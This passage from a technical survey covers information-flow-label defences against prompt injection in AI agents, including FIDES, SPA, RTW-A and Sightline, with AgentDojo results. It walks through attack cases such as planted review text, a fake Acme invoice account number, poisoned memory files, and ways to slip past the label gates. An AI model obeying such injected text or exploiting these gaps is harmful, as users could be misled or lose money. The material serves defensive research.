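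One bit is too little to carry a new instruction, but it can determine whether the agent acts. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to book a specific Paris hotel on specific dates if its rating is above 4. The agent asks the isolated model about the reviews, reveals the answer "true" to the planner and makes the reservation. Text planted in a review might have changed the answer from "false" to "true". The attacker would have gained a booking, but could not have changed the hotel or the dates, because those came from the user. If the agent had instead been asked to pay an invoice only if it looked genuine, the same change from "false" to "true" would have made it send the money.

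Short answers can also add up to a lot of information. A choice from k options carries up to log₂ k bits, and twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases. The join of two bool labels is again bool, so the label alone does not show how many answers the agent has combined. An operator who relies on this exception would need to limit the number of questions as well as their type.

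### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. They paired each user task with every attack task in its setting and averaged the results over five runs. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, a basic agent carried out 152 injections. FIDES without its checks carried out 21, because the planner could reveal untrusted variables and continue. The best filter reported for the benchmark, which removes unneeded tools before the task starts, allowed 20. With the checks on, neither the basic agent nor FIDES carried out any.

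The researchers reviewed the results manually and excluded from these counts any calls that the software had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer, such as planted praise for a hotel. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against the full system. FIDES does not try to stop changes of wording, but it labels the text as untrusted and relies on the interface to warn the user. This leaves a gap if an agent has memory and the label does not stay with the text, because the agent could save the praise in a note.

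The test also used better labels than would be likely in a real deployment. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. The zero therefore shows that the enforcement works when the labels match the attacks, but not how often they would match in practice.

The cost appears in the share of tasks completed when there is no attack:

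| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

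Hiding text in variables recovers some of the performance lost to the context label, about 8 percentage points on average with GPT-4o and 16 with the reasoning model o1. Travel is the exception. Many of its tasks need only tools that the policy allows in an untrusted context, so there was little performance to recover, and the variables mostly hindered GPT-4o.

Banking and Slack remain hard because over 40% of their tasks depend on what the agent reads. Several banking tasks ask it to open a file and follow the instructions inside, which the policy is meant to prevent. Hiding text can also lead the agent to guess. In one task, it was to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It never looked at the hidden subject lines, judged a payment suspicious by its size and changed the password. The software allowed the change because the context was still trusted. These runs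 did not use constrained decoding, so they do not test the typed answers.

### How often a human has to be asked

When FIDES blocks a call, the agent can ask the user for approval. Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of the FIDES researchers, argue that the burden of protection should therefore be measured by counting these requests. Many deployed agents already ask for approval before consequential actions, but earlier studies compared a protected agent that could never ask with an unprotected one that in effect had unlimited approval.

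Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in a run τ that fail the policy and so need human approval. The human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v(τ) over all successfully completed tasks. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v(τ) ≤ k. TCR@0 is the share it completes with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with any number of approvals.

They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose model knows the labels and policies. Before it reveals a variable, it has to explain in a plan why this is necessary and which calls will follow. It can also ask the user to endorse the hidden text itself. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, a single endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. On AgentDojo with GPT-5, the agents compared as follows:

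| Agent | TCR@∞ | TCR@0 | Human-in-the-loop load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Basic, asks only when labels fail the policy | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia's load was 23.8 and FIDES's was 7.8, partly because FIDES completed fewer tasks and the load counts only completed ones. Prudentia also uses far more input. For a banking task with GPT-4o, the average input was about 1,000 tokens for the basic agent with labels, 7,700 for FIDES and 22,600 for Prudentia, though most of it was cached and therefore cheaper.

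The measure counts interruptions and assumes that the human answers correctly. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that people who see too many prompts start approving without reading, which is a reason to ask less often. But endorsing an email has a broader effect than approving one payment the user has seen, because it makes every sentence in the email trusted, including any the user skimmed. The researchers leave it to future work to design a prompt that would help the user with this.

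Costa and colleagues mention that a system might also endorse text without asking anyone, by raising a document's label from U to T after an injection detector passes it. Given how detectors performed on MPBench, this would label many false claims as trusted.

### Confining the taint to a subagent

A quarantined model without tools can summarise a page, but it cannot follow a link on it or look up a second source. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) removes this restriction with a system called ELBA. The model writes its actions as a program in Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows what side effects it can have. A type checker examines each program before it runs and sends it back to the model if it breaks the rules.

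ELBA uses LIO, an existing Haskell library, for labels. LIO keeps a current label that rises with everything the program reads, much like the context label in FIDES. A function called toLabeled runs part of the program in isolation, where the label can rise as far as necessary without changing the label outside. The result comes back in a sealed container that the outer program can pass on without opening.

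When the isolated part is an agent, the taint stays with that subagent. The subagent keeps its tools, and the library checks the current label at each call. After reading an untrusted page, the subagent could still run a search that the policy allows, but could not make a payment that requires a trusted label. The outer agent can pass the sealed result to a tool that accepts labelled data, and becomes tainted only if it opens the result.

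Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL, but not with FIDES, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. With policies on and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few tasks, but the larger set of runs under attack showed a similar one. ELBA took about three times as long because it writes new programs as data comes in.

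No attack succeeded against either system, even with all policies off. The benchmark's standard attacks no longer work on these models, so repeating the FIDES test on them would reveal little about the labels. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated the worst case by replacing a subagent's instructions with the attacker's text whenever it read an injection. Without policies, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded. With policies, none of the 735 runs per model led to a violation, but the number of completed tasks fell from 494–558 to 294–351. This is better evidence for the method than the lack of successful attacks on AgentDojo, because the simulation assumes that the model already follows the injected instructions.

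Types can also record provenance. In another experiment, the agent had to compile bibliographies and could write only entries of a type called Trusted, which it could obtain from a publications database but not create itself. None of its 925 citations had an invented author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The agent could select and sort entries but not rewrite them, so the method suits facts that don't need rewording. It doesn't suit merged summaries, because they are new text that can't be obtained from a database.

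### The Acme note, with and without its label

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES is available to developers as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Labels pass automatically through tool calls. Suppose an agent that uses FIDES handles the Acme memory.

Under the simple rule, the user's message sets the context label to (T, H), and the web page raises it to (U, H). The whole note, including the date, is then labeled (U, H), as in the earlier table.

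Variables let the date and the account number carry separate labels. The software hides the page in a variable because the page's label, (U, L), is not at or below (T, H). An isolated model then extracts the account number into a second variable, which gets the join of the two labels, (U, H). The planner can save the date in one call and the account variable in another. The date keeps the label (T, H), and here the separation is genuine because the page was not in the planner's input when it wrote "the 1st". Later, the agent can rely on the date and ask the user to endorse only the account number.

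The gain is lost if the planner saves both facts in a single call, because the rule for writes joins the labels of all the arguments and the whole note becomes (U, H). The same happens if the agent later consolidates its memory by having a model read both notes and write one.

All this also assumes that the note still has its label when the agent reads it back. In the formal model of FIDES, stored data keeps its label. In the experiments, small wrapper functions attached labels each time a tool read something. Every AgentDojo task starts from a fixed initial state, so the tests never carried a note from one session to the next. Costa and colleagues assume that either the data comes with labels or the software can infer them. The software can infer an email's label from its sender and recipients, but a sentence in a plain text file has no such information.

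If the agent saves only the sentence, without its label, the software has to choose one in the next session. SPA and re-entry tracking address this problem by keeping labels between sessions. If the software chooses T because the agent wrote the file, the digits from the web page become trusted and the payment goes through. If it chooses U for everything in memory, the attack fails, but the agent can no longer act on the payment date or anything else the user asked it to remember. The software also loses the user's endorsements, so if she had already checked the digits against a paper invoice, it would have to ask her again.

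## How SPA and re-entry tracking keep labels after a session ends

Two designs from 2026, SPA and RTW-A, store each label with the data it describes, so the label does not have to be inferred in a later session. SPA is for agents that keep results as separate records, and its planner never receives their contents. RTW-A is for agents that keep notes in ordinary files and later load them back into the model's input, as OpenClaw-style personal assistants do.

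### A complete plan before any tool runs

In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan is a small program with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query an isolated model, show something to the user, branch on a condition, and loop over a list. Ordinary software checks the plan and, if it passes, runs it exactly as written. If the check fails, the request ends. The software doesn't tell the planner why, because the planner could use that information to keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed.

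A web page that the agent reads while running the plan cannot add a step, because the planner has already finished, but it can supply a bad value. If the user asks the agent to pay the account named in an invoice, and an attacker wrote that invoice, the agent will pay the attacker even though it follows the plan exactly. SPA therefore labels the values as well.

Because the plan is a program, software can check its flows in advance, much as Denning and Denning's compiler does. With more restrictive labels ranked higher, the label of a step is

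ℓ_step = pc ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels of the values it uses, and pc is the label of the request and of any conditions or lists that determine whether the step runs. A tool call passes if ℓ_step ⊑ ℓ_tool, the most restrictive label the tool accepts. The result gets ℓ_step joined with a baseline for that tool, so a web search returns untrusted text even if the search terms were trusted. Anything the isolated model writes gets ℓ_step, so summarising an untrusted email gives an untrusted summary.

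The pc term covers the implicit flows that FIDES accepts. In the clinic example, the booking step would inherit the private message's secrecy label, and the software would reject the plan if outsiders could see the booking. It would also reject the Paris hotel booking, because untrusted reviews determine whether that booking happens.

### How a later request uses a tainted result

After a successful request, SPA stores each result from a tool or the isolated model as a record with a value, a label and a description. The description gives the data format, the step's purpose, the result's meaning and the request that produced it. The planner wrote the purpose and meaning before the tool ran, so an attacker's text in the result could not have influenced them.

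In later requests, the planner receives the descriptions and the user's earlier requests, but not the stored values or their labels. To use a record, it adds a retrieve step to the plan. The software then loads the value and restores its old label, joined with the current pc.

Hiding the values from the planner also keeps the labels correct. When the planner writes a constant into a plan, SPA gives it the label of the user's request. If the planner could read a stored web page, it could copy an account number from the page into the plan as a constant, and SPA would treat the number as trusted.

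Girrens and Wang's main example is also about a supplier called Acme. On Monday, a user asks her agent to fetch an Acme invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and a hidden instruction. On Tuesday, she asks the agent to pay it. The planner sees that a record with the invoice details exists and writes a plan to retrieve it and make the payment. The hidden instruction doesn't affect this plan because the planner never reads it. The account number would come back with the label U, so the software rejects the plan before any step runs.

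This protects the user, but it would also stop her from paying a genuine invoice, because SPA has no way to endorse a stored value. She could get around this by typing the account number into her request, which would give the number the request's label.

### What the tests of SPA measured

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their own version, which spreads each task over two to five requests. They tested each setup in 949 attack runs.

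| Setup | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, no label checks | 53.0% | 54.7% | 0.4% |
| One request, label checks | 29.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Several requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Several requests, label checks | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |
| Several requests, no label checks, planner sees stored values | 65.9% | 66.8% | 0.6% |

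Few attacks succeeded even without label checks. The 0.4% in the first row represents four runs, all on one banking task. In each run, the isolated model read planted text and the attacker's values reached a tool. Three runs ended in unauthorised transfers and one in a password change. Label checks stopped all four attacks. The 0.2% in the fourth row represents about two runs, but the true figure may be zero because AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful even though SPA had rejected the plan.

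These results provide little evidence about delayed attacks. Showing stored values to the planner should have made such attacks much easier, but the success rate rose only to 0.6%. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the benchmark's attacks were not designed to wait for a later request. The test also reset the agent's stored records after each task, so no label had to last longer than five requests.

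In the tests with several requests, the checks stopped about 45% of runs, and task completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The checks usually stopped a run because its plan passed outside text to a tool that required trusted input, which many ordinary tasks need to do. SPA also gives each result a single label, whereas FIDES can label an email's fields separately. Girrens and Wang suggest that labels for individual fields and a limited form of endorsement could recover some of the lost tasks.

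Hiding stored values from the planner hurt performance much less. Without label checks, the planner retrieved a suitable record in 95.4% of the cases where an earlier request had stored one, so a description is usually enough to find it. An optional mode also hides the descriptions of installed tools, which a malicious tool could use to influence the planner. This mode failed in about three quarters of runs because the software couldn't match the tools the planner had assumed to the ones installed.

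A newer design, *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), adds the missing endorsement. It also hides untrusted memories from the planner, but a user or a checking model can confirm an exact value for use with a specific tool. The software saves the confirmation, so a user who has checked Acme's account number against a paper invoice doesn't have to do it again next month. No attacks succeeded in *PerMIT*'s tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which planted text stays inactive until a later session. However, a confirmation does not depend on the purpose, the date or the other arguments of the call. Once the user has confirmed the account for the payment tool, the agent can use it for a different payment without asking her about the account again.

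### Opaque and exposed reads

SPA doesn't suit an agent that works from free-form notes, because its planner cannot read them. In the defence part of *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) propose RTW-A for agents that do reread their own files. It is meant to prevent a sequence of three events,

W(f) ≺ R↑(f) ≺ A_H,

where ≺ means "happens before". The agent writes text influenced by an outsider to a file f, later reads the file back into the model's input, and then takes a high-risk action. Ordinary file permissions don't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to do each of the three things. The later session may not look suspicious either. In tests of attacks through saved files, *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) found that reading a poisoned memory file and acting on it was byte-for-byte identical to normal use.

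Zha and Wang distinguish two kinds of read. In an opaque read, a trusted program reads the file and returns only a limited result, such as an error code or whether the format is valid. This is safe because the file's text cannot reach the model. In an exposed read, the contents, or a free-form description of them, reach the model or another component that can direct actions. This can be more dangerous than a write because it can change what the agent does next.

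After an exposed read of untrusted content, the software marks the model's current state as contaminated and everything the model then writes as "tainted-derived", whatever the text contains. In lattice terms, each file written in this state gets the label U, much as FIDES labels a reply based on everything in its context. Unlike FIDES, RTW-A keeps the label with the file across sessions, even if someone renames the file.

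Zha and Wang justify this broad rule by arguing that it is undecidable in general whether content the model has read materially influenced a later decision, meaning that no procedure can answer correctly in every case. They don't prove this, but it is plausible for an agent that can write and run arbitrary programs, since whether such a program will ever finish is itself undecidable. A single model reply is a finite computation, so the obstacles there are the amount of computation needed and agreeing on what counts as influence. The argument therefore rules out a perfect tracker for all agents, but not a useful approximation for some of them.

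The model can't remove the label from its own output, because a web page that can cause it to make a payment may also cause it to call a note clean. Something outside the model has to endorse the text, a step Zha and Wang call declassification. The endorsement can come from a person's approval, a verified signature or a program that checks the format and extracts a limited value. Starting a new conversation clears the model's contaminated state, but not the labels on the files it wrote.

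### What the agent can no longer do

A contaminated agent can still summarise, classify and analyse text, and write ordinary files. The software blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them. These include running shell commands, using email or the network, messaging other agents, changing permissions, and writing to scripts, trusted memory or files that load automatically.

Another rule applies before the agent opens a file that is already tainted:

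Tainted(f) ∧ R↑(f) ∧ HighCap ⇒ deny.

HighCap means the agent can still take high-risk actions, so it has to either give up that ability before reading the file or leave the file unread.

Suppose the agent has five clean files: notes, calendar, budget, tasks and contacts. None of them loads automatically. In the first session, the agent opens the web page with Acme's account number and adds the number to its notes. It never opens the page again.

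| Session | Agent reads | Agent writes | Tainted files afterwards | Action that now needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Web page | Notes | 1 of 5 | Emailing the bookkeeper about Acme |
| 2 | Notes, calendar | Calendar, budget | 3 of 5 | Scheduling the payment |
| 3 | Calendar | Tasks | 4 of 5 | Emailing the week's task list |

By the third session, four of the five files are tainted, and the user has to approve an email that may have nothing to do with Acme. The contacts file is clean because the agent hasn't written to it since reading the page. The mark on the tasks file doesn't show which source caused the taint. Tracing the source would require a derivation graph like the one in *MemLineage* (2026).

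An agent can reduce the damage by changing the order of its work. If it had saved the payment date in a separate file before opening the page, that file would have stayed clean, and the second session could have used the date without giving up any powers. This doesn't help when the agent has to combine old notes with new pages, which is much of what memory is for.

### Whether an agent can work under this rule

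Zha and Wang prove that no attacker-controlled content can complete the three-event sequence under RTW-A. The proof assumes that the software intercepts every exposed read and high-risk action, that labels persist and start out correct, and that only something outside the model can clear them. It also assumes that the software denies high-risk actions in a contaminated state, but the design lets an operator ask for approval instead. If a user approves the wrong action, the sequence can complete.

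*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof for a related rule. If an agent's first untrusted read permanently removes every tool that an injection could call, an injection cannot make the agent leak anything it wouldn't have leaked with a model that ignores injections. The proof assumes that the agent fixes its plan in advance and that the injection makes a single call, and it covers leaks but not other harmful actions. It supports removing tools early, but it does not cover an agent that chooses each step after rereading its notes.

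Dongol also points out that a monitor that refuses every call would meet this definition of security, so usefulness needs a separate test. There is little evidence about RTW-A's usefulness. Zha and Wang applied it to one of their three agent frameworks and report that it blocked every attack they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. They give no task completion rates or approval counts, and they have withheld delay measurements until the affected developers can respond.

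*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how labels spread without endorsement among agents that remember every label they encounter. The simulated labels marked sensitive data, but they spread by the same rule as taint. Letting agents communicate directly or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced the share of restricted tool calls, but no arrangement prevented the spread. The simulation used no language models, so it doesn't measure how much useful work a real assistant would lose.

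RTW-A keeps memory usable mainly by dividing it in two. The model can write freely to a candidate store, which never loads automatically. The software promotes an entry to trusted memory only if it has an approved format, an allowed source and scope, limited authority and an expiry date. A free-form instruction such as "always send invoices to this address" fails the format check. Later sessions can load trusted memory without becoming contaminated.

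However, a false account number can have a valid format, so only the source rule would keep the 4471 out of trusted memory. If the operator lets web pages supply account numbers, the false number becomes trusted; otherwise, the user has to confirm each number that comes from a page. The payment date would fit a structured record, but a note about how the user likes her emails written might not, in which case it would stay in the tainted files.

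RTW-A's restrictions may be acceptable for an agent that mostly drafts text for a person to send. But an assistant that browses every day, keeps free-form notes and acts on its own would soon have to choose between reading its notes and using its tools, or ask for approval so often that the user stops checking the requests.

Some systems avoid this by letting labels expire. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a tool for tracing the effects of an agent's actions, stores labels on files and passes them to any process that opens the file. It limits their spread by starting a new chain with each independent prompt and blocking labels from other sessions. This keeps its records manageable, but a security gate with the same rule would miss the Acme account number when the agent read its notes in a new session.

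## When the labels of sources that did not matter can be dropped

Under FIDES and RTW-A, an agent that reads three documents and uses only the two trusted ones still writes an untrusted note. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to drop the third document's label. Their software looks for a subset of the documents that has a less restrictive label and supports the same answer. The model then answers again from that subset alone, and the new answer gets the subset's label. Several of these researchers later worked on FIDES.

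### When a smaller set of documents is enough

Suppose the model receives a request x and a set of documents C, and writes an answer y. The join of the documents' labels is L. For any lower label L′, the software can form the subset

C|L′ = {c ∈ C : ℓ(c) ⊑ L′},

which contains every document whose own label ℓ(c) is at or below L′. If the only labels are T and U, the subset for T is simply all the trusted documents.

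Siddiqui and colleagues call L′ "λ-similar" to L if the utility of the original answer falls by at most λ when the model sees only the subset. They measure utility as negative perplexity, so the condition becomes

PPL(y | x, C|L′) − PPL(y | x, C) ≤ λ, with PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gives to the n tokens of the answer. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 10 means it was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The threshold λ sets the trade-off: a high value drops more labels, but also drops documents that supplied part of the answer.

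This test only scores the existing answer. If a lower label passes, the model writes a new answer from the subset, and the software returns that answer and discards the original. The label is safe because the new answer cannot contain anything from a document the model did not receive. If the test wrongly judges a document irrelevant, the new answer may be worse, but the label is still safe. This also holds when the dropped document contains an injection, because ordinary software removes the document.

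### An irrelevant page and a relevant one

In the Acme case, the agent has three documents: the user's message with the payment date (T), the registry entry with the tax number (T), and the web page with the account number (U). The probabilities below are illustrative, and λ is 0.2, the value Siddiqui and colleagues used for their agent tests.

The user first asks which day Acme is paid, and the model answers "the 1st". With all three documents, it gives each token a probability of 0.95, for a perplexity of 1.05. Without the web page, the probability is 0.90 and the perplexity 1.11. The difference of 0.06 is below the threshold, so the model answers again from the message and the registry entry, and the new answer gets the label T. The agent can now schedule the payment.

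The user then asks for the last four digits of Acme's account. With the page in its context, the model gives each digit of "4471" a probability of 0.95. Without the page, the model can only guess, so each digit has a probability of about 0.1 and the perplexity rises to about 10. The answer therefore keeps the label U.

The ordinary join would have labelled both answers U. Unlike with separate notes, the page is absent here when the model writes the final version of the date.

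The test can miss a short detail in a long summary, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose a 100-token summary mentions the four digits once. Without the page, the probability of each digit falls to 0.1, while the other 96 tokens stay at 0.95. The perplexity rises only from 1.05 to 1.15, so the test drops the page. The new summary gets the label T, but it either omits the account number or contains a made-up one. The label is correct in the sense that the page had no influence on the text, but a made-up account number marked as trusted could still misdirect a payment. Scoring the least likely tokens separately would probably catch this.

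### Searching among many labels

If labels record individual writers, there may be several good subsets. One test question requires the ID numbers and birth dates of two people. Document A covers the first person, B and C each contain one fact about the second, and D contains both of those facts. The answer can come either from A, B and C or from A and D. Neither subset's label is lower than the other's, so the search returns both and the application chooses between them.

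The search starts at the join of all the labels and tests the labels directly below it. It continues below each label that passes and skips everything under any that fails. It returns a label when nothing lower passes. This finds all the lowest passing labels as long as adding a document never makes the answer less likely. Irrelevant text can distract real models, so this condition does not always hold, and the search may miss a better label.

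The method adds one scoring pass and one new answer when the only labels are T and U, but it may have to test up to 2ⁿ subsets when each of n documents has its own label.

Siddiqui and colleagues built two versions. One places the documents in the prompt, as most agents do. The other uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which mixes two predictions:

p(y | x, C) = γ p_kNN(y | x, C) + (1 − γ) p_LM(y | x).

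Here, p_LM does not depend on the documents, p_kNN predicts each token by looking up similar passages in them, and γ sets the balance between the two. A different subset of documents changes only p_kNN, which takes little compute to recalculate, so this version needs only one extra model call per query.

### Results on Llama 2

The researchers tested the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, which was released in 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current agent would gain. As a baseline, they asked the model itself which documents had influenced its answer.

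| Test | Search, 7B | Search, 70B | Asking the model, 7B | Asking the model, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records: found exactly the right labels | 85.9% | 85.9% | 1.6% | 12.7% |
| News articles: improved the label where possible | 56.7% | 39.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Agent conversations: improved the label where possible | 85% | 95% | 45% | 80% |

The first test had 64 questions with 14 documents each, which gives more than 16,000 possible labels per question. The table shows results for the prompt-based version with an extra step that removed labels with little average effect. The nearest-neighbour version found the right labels for only 53.1% and 57.8% of the questions.

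The news test used 240 pairs of reliable and unreliable articles and 3,465 questions written by GPT-4. A better label was possible for only 647 questions, or 19%. In 22.7% of the cases where the 7B model's label improved, the search had dropped a document needed for the answer. According to the paper's introduction, labels improved in at least half of the cases on every dataset, but the 70B model's rate was only 39.3%. These figures are also for an agent that always retrieves the relevant articles. With an ordinary retrieval component, the 7B model's rate fell to 49.8%.

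The agent test is closest to agent memory, but it used only 40 handwritten conversations. The label could improve in 20 of them, so 85% means 17 conversations. In those 20, the answers written from the subset matched the reference answers about as well as the originals did. In the other 20, removing the untrusted document made the match much worse. The agent test was also the only one of the three in which the search scored the model's own answers. The other two scored the correct answers supplied with the dataset, which a deployed agent would not have.

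### The choice of subset as a channel

The new answer contains nothing from the dropped document, but the software used that document to decide what to drop, so someone who can see the decision may learn something about the document.

Suppose a public calendar lists a meeting on Tuesday, and a private email either confirms the day or moves the meeting to Wednesday. If the email confirms it, the answer "Tuesday" is just as likely without the email, so the answer's label drops to public and the agent may post it. If the email moves the meeting, the answer "Wednesday" depends on the email, so the answer keeps its secret label and the gate blocks the post. Anyone watching for the post can therefore tell whether the email confirmed or moved the meeting, which is an implicit flow in Denning's sense.

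Siddiqui and colleagues compare their method to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level and replaces data above that level with dummy values. Secure multi-execution produces the public output whatever the secrets are, but in their method the secret documents help determine whether an answer becomes public. Their guarantee that an answer depends only on documents at or below its label therefore covers the answer's text, but not the decision to release it under that label.

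An attacker can use the same channel against integrity. If the only labels are T and U, a malicious page cannot change which trusted documents the model uses for its new answer. It can only affect whether the label falls, a binary outcome much like the yes-or-no answers in FIDES. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text to keep the label from ever improving.

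Finer labels give an attacker more ways to influence the answer. Suppose the agent has an old invoice with Acme's former account and a newer letter with the current one, both from trusted writers but with different labels. A web page repeats the former account, and the model answers with it. The invoice alone makes this answer likely, so the search may drop the letter along with the page. The new answer then comes from a genuine invoice and has a trusted label, but it names the wrong account.

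The software can close this channel by choosing the subset before the model reads anything untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues note that if the required label is known in advance, the software can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below it. Before a payment, for example, the agent would always work from trusted documents. The request and the search terms would also have to be trusted, since a web page that influenced the search terms could change which documents the search returns.

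The method also lets a user endorse a fact by repeating it. If she types the digits 4471 from a paper invoice, her message is enough to support the answer, and the software can drop the page's label. This makes labelling errors more dangerous in an agent with memory, because if an earlier session wrongly stored the digits as trusted, that note would support the answer just as her message does.

### Measuring influence on an existing answer

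A method that takes less computation keeps the original answer and estimates which sources influenced it. This avoids generating a second answer that might be worse. But if the software wrongly drops an untrusted source's label, the answer may be labeled as trusted even though that source was in the model's input and influenced it.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of measuring influence and proves that some must fail in certain cases. One common method removes each source in turn and checks how much less likely the answer becomes. If two web pages both contain the digits 4471, removing either one changes nothing, so the test wrongly finds that neither mattered. The search by Siddiqui and colleagues avoids this mistake because it tests the remaining documents together, with all the dropped ones left out. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the removal method scored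 93–97% at distinguishing a source from an irrelevant one, but 54–69% after they added two copies of the source's text (50% is chance).

Gradient-based methods, which measure how much a tiny change in the input would change the output, work poorly when the model assigns high probability to its answer. Their signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the output token. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 99.9%, the signal is close to zero even if a single source determined that answer.

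Sightline, the researchers' own tool, instead uses attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. A classifier trained on labelled examples predicts which of the attended sources affected the answer. To set the classifier's threshold, the researchers take one source known to have mattered from each of n groups of calls and sort these sources by score. The threshold is the k-th lowest score, where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ and α is the acceptable miss rate. With 999 groups and α = 1%, it is the tenth lowest score. If new calls come from the same distribution, the chance of missing a source that mattered is at most 1% on average.

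Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on four small open models, using prompts from 2,103 groups of related code repositories. At a miss rate of about 1%, it dropped 44–66% of the unnecessary labels, compared with 22–38% for the best alternative on each model. Only 12–14% of the inputs had no effect on the output, so even a perfect method would have removed only about one label in eight in these programs. An agent that loads many old notes may read more irrelevant material, but the tests did not measure this.

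Sightline was also tested on AgentDojo with an agent running Qwen3-8B, this time allowing a miss rate of 5%. It removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy like the one in FIDES still blocked all 34 attack calls. Zero failures in 34 calls is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The statistical guarantee assumes that new calls resemble the calibration calls. An attacker could break this assumption by writing text that influences the model while scoring low on the classifier, which AgentDojo's attacks do not try to do.

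*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a more cautious design for private data. The design keeps every label and has a language model check whether an outgoing message derives from any labelled record.

### Three research directions

Propagating labels accurately through a language model remains an open problem. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) call it "flow arithmetic" in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, by many of the same researchers, proposes three directions: graded labels, interventions on the inputs, and reading the model's internals.

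**Graded labels** record how much of a source reached the output. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) uses five levels, from no information to full preservation. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, calculate a number of bits. Their method imagines adding a little random noise to the model's numerical representation of a passage and estimates how much the next token would reveal about that noise:

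GIF = ½ log det(I + τM).

Here, τ is the variance of the noise, I is the identity matrix, and M describes how strongly small changes to the passage shift the probabilities of the next token. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the remaining text.

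GIF provably does not underestimate the flow as the noise approaches zero. But this is little help in predicting what would happen if an attacker replaced the passage with a different one. GIF also has the problem with confident answers, where Xu and colleagues found it much weaker than Sightline.

Even with an exact measure, the operator would still have to decide how many bits are safe. Four account digits can carry about 13 bits, but a decision about whether to make a payment needs only one. A limit low enough to block that decision would block almost everything else. Štorek and colleagues therefore also use GIF to find suspicious passages and have a small language model make the final decision, so the gate again depends on a model's judgement.

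**Interventions** change or remove an input and measure the effect, as Siddiqui and colleagues do. NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual audit of this kind, and MemLineage stores attribution weights with memories. It is hard to know which changes to try. Xu and colleagues found 84 cases where one replacement for a source left the output unchanged but another altered it. The removal method detected the source's influence in only 46% of them. Testing every combination of 20 sources would take more than a million runs. Zha and Wang's undecidability argument also applies to such tests.

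**Reading the model's internals** would ideally let software follow the model's computation as it follows program code. Attention makes part of this possible. Xu and colleagues prove that in a standard transformer, the usual architecture for language models, a small change to a source can affect later tokens only through attention. However, a model can attend strongly to text it does not use and very weakly to text that matters. In one example that Xu and colleagues constructed, the attention weight was about two billionths, yet changing the source reversed the output. A low weight is therefore not enough to justify dropping a label.

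Another obstacle is that most companies do not let outsiders inspect their commercial models. Sightline can instead run an open model over the same prompt and answer and use that model's attention. Xu and colleagues tested this by treating each of their four open models as closed. The substitute was nearly as accurate as reading the model itself, but they did not try it on a commercial model. Some newer designs also move information without attention. Only 4 of the 42 layers in Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, one of the four models, are attention layers, and Sightline was least accurate when reading that model.

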